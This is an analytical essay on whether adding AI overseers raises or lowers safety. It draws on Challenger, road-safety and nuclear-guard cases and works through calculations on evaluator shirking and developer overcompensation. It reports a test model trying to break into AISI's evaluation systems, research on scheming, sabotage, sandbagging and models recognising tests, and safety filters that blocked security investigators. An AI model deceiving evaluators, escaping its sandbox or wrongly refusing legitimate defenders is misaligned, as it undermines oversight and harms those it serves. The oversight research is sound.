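The response to the attack includes a clearer case of one safeguard obstructing another. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the intrusion with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked their requests for containing real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to an openly available model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take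 days. It advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

### How much time overseers have

Most AI oversight is complex but loosely coupled, so it is closer to a university than to a nuclear plant on Perrow's grid. The tightly coupled exceptions matter more than the total number of overseers.

| Interaction | Time to correct a mistake | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents share a service during a test | Minutes to days | Tight |
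| An overseer passes on model weights or dangerous findings | Almost none once someone leaks them | Tight |
| A developer publishes weights after a mistaken approval | None, because others can keep copies | Tight |
| Other overseers rely on a mistaken approval of an online model | Days to months, if the developer can withdraw it | Loose |
| A state receives an incomplete incident report | Days or weeks, unless the danger is spreading | Usually loose |
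| Two auditors disagree about a company's paperwork | Months | Loose |

In the Hugging Face case, the agents were running commands on the company's computers about three days after their first message on the new board. New York and Illinois will give developers roughly that long to report an incident. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, nine days after it happened. A regulator that waits for reports can investigate such an attack but will learn of it too late to stop it.

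Adding an auditor to the slow part of the system is therefore unlikely to cause the kind of accident Perrow described, but it may still cause confusion. Perrow cites Lee Clarke's study of a dioxin spill in an 18-storey government building in Binghamton, New York. The accident was simple, but the organizations fought over its cause, who was responsible and who should control the clean-up. Perrow thought that a group of organizations could have a system accident of its own. He also came to believe that loosely connected organizations can be resilient, because people work around failures in ways no engineer planned. An overseer has this kind of alternative if it can get information from an employee when a company's report is late.

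Where faults spread quickly, it would be better to loosen the coupling between parts of the system before adding another safety organization. A developer can keep agents on separate machines, remove services they share and make tests stop automatically when a monitor fails. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like the sailor who can abort a landing, someone close to the danger can stop the activity without permission. Restarting it can wait for people who understand the whole system.

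Leveson and colleagues explain why breaking off a landing is safer at an aircraft carrier than at a busy airport. The sky around a carrier is usually fairly empty, so the aircraft can safely go around again. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from another runway. Similarly, stopping an AI test is usually safe, but suddenly switching off a model that a hospital relies on might not be. An overseer who can switch off a model would therefore need to know what depends on it and have a replacement ready.

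## Checking whether added safeguards encourage greater risks

Overcompensation is the last of Sagan's three mechanisms. The safeguard works as intended, but people end up no safer because someone uses the extra margin to go faster or do more. Unlike shirking, it involves a change in behaviour by the party under inspection. An evaluator is shirking if it skims a model's test results because a regulator will also read them. A developer is overcompensating if it submits a riskier model because it expects the regulator to catch any problem, even if the evaluator and the regulator work as hard as ever.

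### The break-even point

Expected harm is the number of risky acts multiplied by the average harm from each. If a safeguard halves the harm per act and the operator doubles the number of acts, expected harm stays the same. If the safeguard cuts the harm per act by four-fifths, the operator would have to perform five times as many risky acts to cancel the benefit.

In an earlier example, an outside evaluator with a veto cut the share of dangerous systems that a developer released from 20% to 4%. If the developer responded by building twice as many dangerous systems, it would release 60% fewer of them than before instead of 80% fewer, which would erase a quarter of the benefit.

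The developer could also use the safety margin the evaluator adds to test less. Suppose its own team catches 80% of dangers and a weaker evaluator catches half of the rest, so 10% get past both. If the team cuts its testing until it catches only 60%, the share that gets past both rises to 20%, the same as before the evaluator was added, and any further cut lets through more dangers than before.

After an accident, it is hard to prove that anyone took a greater risk because of a safeguard. In June 1988, an Airbus A320 flew too low at an air show at Habsheim in France and hit a line of trees. Downer cites a commentator who thought the pilot had trusted the flight computer to get him out of any trouble, but the pilot blamed a faulty altimeter. The loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger is much better documented.

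### The second O-ring

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them to keep hot gas from escaping. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, adapted the design from the Air Force's Titan rocket, which had one O-ring in each joint, and added a second as a backup. On January 28, 1986, a joint in Challenger's right booster leaked, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

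The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, traced the joint's history. Fitting the second ring required a longer joint, which bent more easily than Titan's. In a 1977 test, pressure inside the booster pulled the metal surfaces apart instead of pressing them together, which could leave the second ring with nothing to seal against. NASA still classed the joint as redundant in 1980. It removed that label in December 1982, after further tests, but several managers still believed the backup would work unless the parts fitted together unusually badly.

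In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its booster joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch up to then. Hot gas got past the first sealing ring in one of the joints between segments, and heat reached the second ring. NASA's top-level review the next month called the damage acceptable because of "limited exposure time and redundancy." NASA had stopped classifying the second ring as a backup more than two years earlier, but officials were still relying on it as one.

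Thiokol then tested how well the rings sprang back when the metal moved away from them. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Cold therefore weakened both rings, and in a booster the second ring had only a slight chance of sealing if the first failed more than a third of a second after ignition.

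The forecast for Challenger's launch was 22 to 26°F, according to *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), and the Commission put the temperature of the joints at 31°F. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, but its managers overruled them that night. Vice's *how mistakes were made* quotes Thiokol's final reasoning from a NASA report: the first O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and if it failed to seal, "the secondary is in position and will."

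### Whether the backup made NASA bolder

Drawing on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work, Downer suggests that "redundancy-induced overconfidence" might explain the launch decision. He treats this as closely related to Sagan's overcompensation, in which designers who trust a backup see less need for other precautions, such as rigorous testing.

The Commission and Vaughan give this belief different weight. In the Commission's account, NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise the flaw, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a flight risk. Trusting the second ring was one of several errors, and it contradicted NASA's classification.

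Vaughan (1997) argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that from the first shuttle flight in 1981, "the belief in redundancy" became the dominant ideology of the engineers and managers who worked on the joint. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she rejects the story that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as writing, "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'." In her account, each safe return made a little more damage seem normal, a process she named the normalization of deviance.

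This was overcompensation only if NASA would have been more careful with a single-ring joint, and there is some evidence that it would have been. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told the Commission that if he had known in 1982 that the seal wasn't redundant, he would have insisted on starting a design change immediately. That is easier to say after an accident, but it suggests that believing there was a backup kept at least one senior official from acting.

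There is also evidence against the idea that the backup encouraged managers to take the risk. When NASA removed the redundant label, Thiokol wrote a justification for flying with a single working ring, based partly on Titan's good record. This gave managers an argument for flying even without a backup.

The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 also suggests that an organization can accept damage even without a backup. Vaughan describes how NASA grew used to foam breaking off the fuel tank and striking the shuttle, much as it had grown used to eroded O-rings. The foam strike that led to Columbia's loss damaged its heat shield, which NASA's rules specifically exempted from redundancy requirements. Challenger is therefore strong evidence that people relied on a backup they hadn't shown to work, but weaker evidence that the backup led them to take risks they would have refused without it.

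### What drivers do with safer cars

Road safety offers far more data than two shuttle accidents. Sam Peltzman, an economist, made the best-known claim about overcompensation in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). From the mid-1960s, American rules required seat belts, padded dashboards, collapsible steering columns and other devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman concluded that the rules hadn't reduced deaths at all. He argued that drivers go faster when a crash is less likely to kill them. Part of his data suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents.

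Most later research has found a smaller offset. Britain made front seat belts compulsory in 1983, and use rose from about 40% to about 95%. *The Effects of Seat Belt Legislation on British Road Casualties* (Andrew Harvey and James Durbin, 1986) estimated that deaths fell by about 18% among drivers and 25% among front-seat passengers. If a belt cuts the risk of death by 45%, a common American estimate, the increase in use should have reduced deaths by about 30%. On that rough calculation, drivers lost two-fifths of the expected benefit and front-seat passengers lost about a sixth.

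Faster driving might explain the shortfall, but the few people who still refused to wear belts may also have been the most reckless drivers. Harvey and Durbin also estimated that deaths rose by about 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists, as Peltzman would have predicted. But when they counted deaths and serious injuries together, the total for pedestrians hardly changed, which is hard to explain if drivers had become much more dangerous.

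Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*. They found that wearing seat belts saved lives, though fewer than the government had estimated, and they found no significant evidence that wearing them made people drive more carelessly.

Anti-lock brakes may lead drivers to take more risks. In a trial in Munich, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many of the 747 accidents as taxis without them, and observers saw drivers with the brakes take corners more sharply. Clifford Winston and two co-authors (2006) found no significant effect of airbags or anti-lock brakes on collisions or injuries among drivers in Washington State. They suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips.

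According to James Hedlund's review *Risky Business* (2000), people are more likely to offset a safeguard if they notice it, if it affects them, if they have a reason to take more risk, and if they are free to change what they do. Drivers notice anti-lock brakes, for example, because they can feel them working, but they soon forget they are wearing a seat belt.

### AI developers and the next layer of checks

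An AI developer meets all four of Hedlund's conditions. It knows when an outside evaluator will test its model, the evaluator's findings can affect the model's release, it can earn more by releasing sooner, and it controls its own testing. Other people may bear much of the harm, as pedestrians do when drivers take risks. AI developers could therefore overcompensate more than ordinary drivers do, although a developer also has a reputation to protect and may have to pay damages.

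A developer is unlikely to announce that it tests less because outsiders also test, so there is little public evidence. Shorter testing alone doesn't prove overcompensation. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, 2025) reported that some testers had only days to assess models, down from months. Its sources attributed the change to competition, not to confidence in someone else's checks.

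In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic came closer to openly accepting greater risk in exchange for stronger safeguards. It applied them to Claude Opus 4 without first establishing that the model was dangerous enough to need them, because it could no longer clearly rule that out. It also said that acting early would simplify releases. This may well have been the safer choice, but it let Anthropic release the model before determining how dangerous it was, so safety depended more on the safeguards.

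Some commitments instead set a margin in advance. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities at least every time a model's effective computing power grew fourfold. It also aimed to set its warning signs early enough to leave room for a sixfold increase. Such a margin makes it harder for a developer to use up the safety that a new evaluator adds. However, Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times since, and developers can also change the frameworks they publish under California's SB 53.

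A developer may also count on a layer of protection that nobody has tested. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. To cause such harm, the model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and DeepMind's tests indicated that it didn't have both.

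The stealth requirement depended on the premise that humans under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind said it supported this premise with "threat modelling and examples," but the six reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short comparison with human employees. They offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

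The CrowdStrike case is stronger because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm. Both cases were accidents, so neither shows that a saboteur would have escaped notice. But if ordinary controls can let through a disastrous change that nobody is hiding, a misaligned model might not need exceptional stealth to get a similar one approved.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests. Their review shows that the company relied on a second layer of protection before demonstrating that it would work, as NASA did with the second O-ring. But the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model, so the review isn't evidence that the company took a greater risk because it trusted human oversight.

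The reviewers also pointed out that some abilities that would undermine the argument make a model more useful, so the developer will keep trying to improve them. The margin could therefore shrink without anyone deciding to take a greater risk. Staff who came to rely too heavily on AI could also let other controls weaken, leaving gaps for a later model to exploit.

### How to detect it

The most direct test is to compare a developer's behavior before and after a new overseer starts work. Useful measures include how many days the developer tests each model, how many planted faults its own team catches, how close its released models come to its danger thresholds, and how much access it gives those models to tools and the internet.

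The check also needs a comparison group. Suppose a developer cuts its testing from 30 days to 20 after an outside evaluator starts work, while similar developers without a new evaluator go from 30 days to 24 because their tools have become faster. Then only about four of the ten days cut could be a response to the evaluator. If the developer's team still catches as many planted faults as before, even losing those four days may not have made its testing less effective.

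A safety limit also has to stay fixed when it becomes inconvenient. NASA and Thiokol calculated that hot gas could erode a booster's first O-ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches of erosion would still seal, which left a margin of about 5%. In April 1985, the first ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, although the second ring held. NASA responded by requiring a formal review of the problem before each launch, but Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, waived that requirement for every flight through Challenger's final flight. When a Commission member suggested to Mulloy that the limits had risen along with the damage, he agreed. An AI developer could avoid this by setting its limits before it sees a model's results and requiring someone outside the product team to approve any change.

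Developers should also test each layer as if the others had failed. In 1980 a committee reviewing the shuttle recommended a pressure test of the booster with one O-ring removed. NASA replied that its existing tests already served the recommendation's purpose. The equivalent for DeepMind's safety case would be to have a skilled employee, or a model instructed to act as a saboteur, try to get harmful but contained changes past the company's ordinary reviewers. The company would then count how many the reviewers catch.

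## Working out whether one more overseer raises or lowers reliability

Suppose a government has one evaluator that can block dangerous AI models and is considering a second, similar one that could also block them. Nobody has measured most of the quantities this decision depends on, so every input below is an assumption.

| Assumed input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models one evaluator catches alone | 75% | Sagan's figure for a lone guard |
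| Dangers that no available method can reveal | 15% | Invented |
| Drop in each evaluator's detection rate once there are two | 0%, 15% or 25% | 15% matches one of Bunn's curves; 25% is about the loss of effort in Cymek, Jahn and Manzey's control-room experiment |
| Models that are dangerous | 5% | Invented |
| Safe models each evaluator blocks | 10% | Invented |
| Models reviewed each year | 20 | Invented |

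If 15% of dangers are invisible, the first evaluator's 75% catch rate for all dangers means it catches 0.75/0.85, or 88.2%, of the visible ones. Suppose the two evaluators miss visible dangers independently. At full effort, both miss 0.118², or 1.4%, of them, so the pair catches 98.6% of visible dangers and 83.8% of all dangers. If each relaxes and catches 15% fewer, each catches 75% of visible dangers, and the pair catches 79.7% of all dangers.

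| Arrangement | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models released per 1,000 reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 75.0% | 12.5 |
| Two, full effort | 83.8% | 8.1 |
| Two, each relaxes by 15% | 79.7% | 10.2 |
| Two, each relaxes by 25% | 75.3% | 12.4 |

The multiplication rule would have predicted that two evaluators catch 94% of dangers. Invisible dangers also make shirking more harmful. Without them, each evaluator could lose a third of its detection rate before the pair did worse than one evaluator working alone. With them, the limit is about 25.5%, because the first evaluator leaves fewer catchable dangers for the second to find.

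The result depends heavily on the invented 15%. If 23% of dangers were invisible and the lone evaluator still caught 75% of all dangers, relaxing by 15% would be enough to cancel the gain.

### The second evaluator's own costs

With 15% shirking, the second evaluator prevents about 2.3 dangerous releases per 1,000 models. Its veto also blocks about 86 more safe models, if shirking doesn't change the false-block rate. Adding it therefore makes sense only if a dangerous release is more than about 36 times as bad as wrongly blocking a safe model.

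The second evaluator can also cause leaks and accidents. If each does as much harm as a dangerous release, there must be fewer than 2.3 per 1,000 models reviewed for the evaluator to reduce total harm. At 20 models a year, the evaluator prevents one dangerous release about every 21 years, and a 1% yearly chance of a leak offsets about a fifth of that benefit. At five models a year, the same chance offsets 85% of the benefit, because the evaluator prevents fewer dangerous releases but its stored copies of models can still leak.

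Accidents can also happen during testing. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a cyber test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model under test tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service. The attempt set off an alert and did no damage.

Developers might also respond by taking greater risks. If the number of dangerous models they submitted rose by 23%, this would cancel the gain from the second evaluator. Smaller problems can also cancel it in combination. Suppose the number of dangerous models rises by 10% and the leak risk is 1% a year. With 15% shirking, the second evaluator still prevents 0.8 harmful events per 1,000 models. With 25% shirking, it causes 1.6 more than it prevents, although none of the three problems alone would have made it do more harm than good.

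### Ghaffarzadegan's simulation

This calculation compares two fixed arrangements, whereas Ghaffarzadegan simulated managers who keep adding guards until they feel safe. He presented the model and its equations in a 2007 paper and published the journal version in 2008.

Ghaffarzadegan's model starts with two risky facilities that need ten guards and have eight. Managers see that security is 20% short and try to enlarge the force by the same percentage. Hiring takes about three months, managers' perception of security lags by about six months, and a budget limits the size of the force. With no other effects, security returns to the desired level. Ghaffarzadegan then added Sagan's mechanisms one at a time and together.

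Common-mode failure, in the form of guards who work for the attackers, made security rise and then fall. This happens because, in his equations, managers can properly vet only ten guards, and infiltration becomes ten times as common when the force grows from eleven to twelve. A single infiltrator also makes the attackers eleven times as strong. The table shows the consequences without delays and small random variations.

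| Guards | Share who are infiltrators | Guards needed to match the attackers | Share of the need met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% | 10.5 | 95% |
| 11 | 0.1% | 11.1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1% | 22 | 55% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 40 | 50% |

In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, security stays just below the target, so managers hire a twelfth guard. Security then collapses, and they respond by hiring more guards. When he let vetting capacity grow with the force, adding guards no longer backfired. The simulation is therefore good evidence that managers should expand vetting before they expand a guard force, but it can't show that real infiltration rises as suddenly as it does in the model.

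Shirking made the infiltration problem worse, but it did not by itself make adding guards backfire, because managers could always make up the loss by hiring more. Under his assumptions, it takes about 17 guards to do the work of ten.

Overcompensation alone didn't cause a backfire either. Operators opened new facilities when security seemed good, but when they perceived a 15% shortfall, they stopped expanding and ran existing facilities less intensively. This correction is built into the simulation, and it works because operators can see that security has fallen. AI developers may not notice that oversight has weakened until a dangerous model causes harm. Even in the simulation, operators expanded until they had little margin left. In longer runs, security eventually collapsed regardless of the attackers' initial strength, though it took longer when they started out weaker.

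### Mock attacks

Bunn wanted to replace assumptions like these with data. American nuclear sites already hold exercises in which mock attackers try to break in, with both sides using laser weapons. Bunn proposed using the results to measure how performance changes with the size of the guard force. Computer models couldn't settle the question, because the software American officials used to simulate battles predicted that more guards would do better without explicitly including effects such as shirking.

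He recommended that outsiders design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. But guards know when an exercise is happening, so they may be more alert than on an ordinary night. The data would also accumulate slowly, because each plant has such an exercise about once every three years, according to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Security* (2016).

Lochbaum also describes how staff learned to pass a simpler test. Inspectors held up cards along a plant's fence to check whether the people watching the cameras could make out the symbols. Because the inspectors used the same few cards at every plant, security staff told the people watching which symbols to expect. The inspectors secretly changed the cards and caught someone who reported a symbol from the old set. If a regulator reuses hidden dangers in its tests of AI evaluators, the evaluators could likewise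 learn what to expect.

### Planted dangers

A regulator could use planted dangers to measure shirking. It would choose some models at random and tell an evaluator that no one else was checking them, but that a second evaluator was also checking the rest. Separate records of each evaluator's findings would show which dangers both missed.

To have an 80% chance of directly detecting a rise in the pair's total from 75% to 79.7% at the usual 5% significance level, the regulator would need about 1,250 dangers under each condition. Detecting a fall in one evaluator's performance from 88.2% to 75% would take only about 130 visible dangers under each condition. The regulator could then estimate the pair's total from that fall and the number of shared misses.

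Existing tests are much smaller. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI auditor found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in models. That is close to the 75% assumed above, but with ten cases the true rate could be from about 35% to 93%. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), three of four teams of researchers found the hidden goal in a single model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used ten models, some trained to underperform deliberately, but only one team tried to identify those. The team couldn't repeat the test after learning the answers, so the researchers couldn't estimate a detection rate.

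AI auditors can repeat a test without remembering the last attempt. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They ran an AI investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools. Its success depended greatly on how they had planted the behaviour. Across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The detection rate for planted dangers may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for dangers that arise naturally.

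The test also needs models with nothing planted in them, or an evaluator that flags every model will get a perfect score. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examined answers from an ordinary model without knowing whether the model had a hidden goal. The auditor correctly concluded that it had none in only 8% to 53% of trials, depending on the instructions the model had received. When the auditor was wrong, it usually described a vague goal that could fit most models.

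### Introducing a new auditor in stages

Planting dangers tests how well overseers detect them, but a regulator also needs to know how developers respond to a new overseer. The Gujarat pollution experiment is a useful model for studying that response. Duflo and colleagues included all 473 eligible factories in two regions and chose half at random for a new audit system. Independent staff repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, and the new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they too made fewer false reports under the new one.

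AI has far fewer developers to randomise, so a regulator could instead randomise by danger area, assigning a second evaluator to a random half of the areas for each model. Outside evaluations already overlap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment evaluations of the same model by AISI and Apollo Research. With ten areas and 20 models a year, the regulator would have 200 cases a year to compare, half of them with a second evaluator. The first evaluator might respond by moving staff to the areas it covered alone, so the regulator would have to check whether a drop in its effort in the shared areas came with a rise in the others.

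Disasters are too rare to use as the measure of success. Under the assumptions above, one evaluator lets through a dangerous model about once every four years, and two evaluators who each relax by 15% let one through about once every five. Noticing the difference would take many decades.

Problems that evaluators find before release are more common, but it is hard to know how much harm each would have caused. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how outside testers found that an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that always refused. But OpenAI's full production safeguards had blocked the requests throughout, so it would be wrong to count the finding as a prevented disaster.

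### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave well because it has recognised a test, which would hide the danger from every evaluator at once. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 showed signs of knowing it was in a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of robot-control tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% otherwise. But one model that suspected a test considered refusing, then carried out the unsafe instruction because it concluded that the testers probably expected it to.

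Removing the runs in which a model mentions a test may not solve the problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely, even when they never mention being tested. Planted-danger tests will overestimate detection if the planted models don't recognise tests but the real ones do.

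The share of dangers that overseers cannot see may also change. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how advances in AI could weaken oversight. A regulator would therefore need to repeat its measurements as models improved.

### Add, strengthen, diversify or merge

The government could improve the existing evaluator instead of adding a second. If the existing evaluator caught 95% of visible dangers, it would catch 80.8% of all dangers, slightly more than two evaluators who each relaxed by 15%. Adding a similar evaluator would catch more only if each relaxed by less than 12%. Improving the existing one also avoids a second veto and another copy of the weights, though it can't catch more than 85% of all dangers unless it adopts new methods.

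Some recent tests suggest large improvements are possible. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's AI auditor flagged only one of three models trained to sabotage the company. Its summaries of thousands of conversations had obscured the evidence against the other two. A human who read the most suspicious conversations identified all three and correctly cleared two harmless models. But the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing, and three cases are too few to establish a detection rate.

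AuditBench allows a rough comparison between adding an auditor and improving one. The basic investigator found 35.5% of planted behaviours. Two would find about 58% if their misses were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because some behaviours are harder for any investigator to find. Giving one investigator a tool that generated many varied prompts also raised its success rate to 58%. But on the hardest models, no tool improved the result by more than about two percentage points.

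Choosing better targets for existing checks can also be more effective than adding checks. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which an Indian regulator doubled inspections for a group of factories and assigned the extra ones at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers estimated that inspections reduced pollution three times as much when the regulator chose which factories to inspect as when the same number were assigned at random.

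If the government adds a body, it should look for one with a different method. Suppose the first evaluator relaxes by 15%, and the second catches only 60% of the dangers the first can see but 40% of those it can't. Together they catch 82.5% of all dangers, more than the strengthened evaluator does. The two options would be equal if the second evaluator caught only about 28% of the dangers the first can't see.

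The evaluators should use their different methods separately. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator reports from another automated auditor, its successes at finding models that deferred to mistaken users rose from 17 to 41 in 64 attempts, but its successes at finding models that withheld information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37. Its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. With the reports, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in many attempts it pursued the other auditor's suspicions instead of its own.

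Merging makes the most sense when two similar bodies already exist and tests show that both have relaxed a lot. If each has relaxed by 25%, a merged body needs to catch only 88.6% of visible dangers to match them, barely more than one evaluator catches at full effort. If each has relaxed by 15%, the merged body must catch about 94%, which may be hard even with the combined staff. A merger also removes one copy of the weights that could leak, but a developer would then need to win over only one evaluator.
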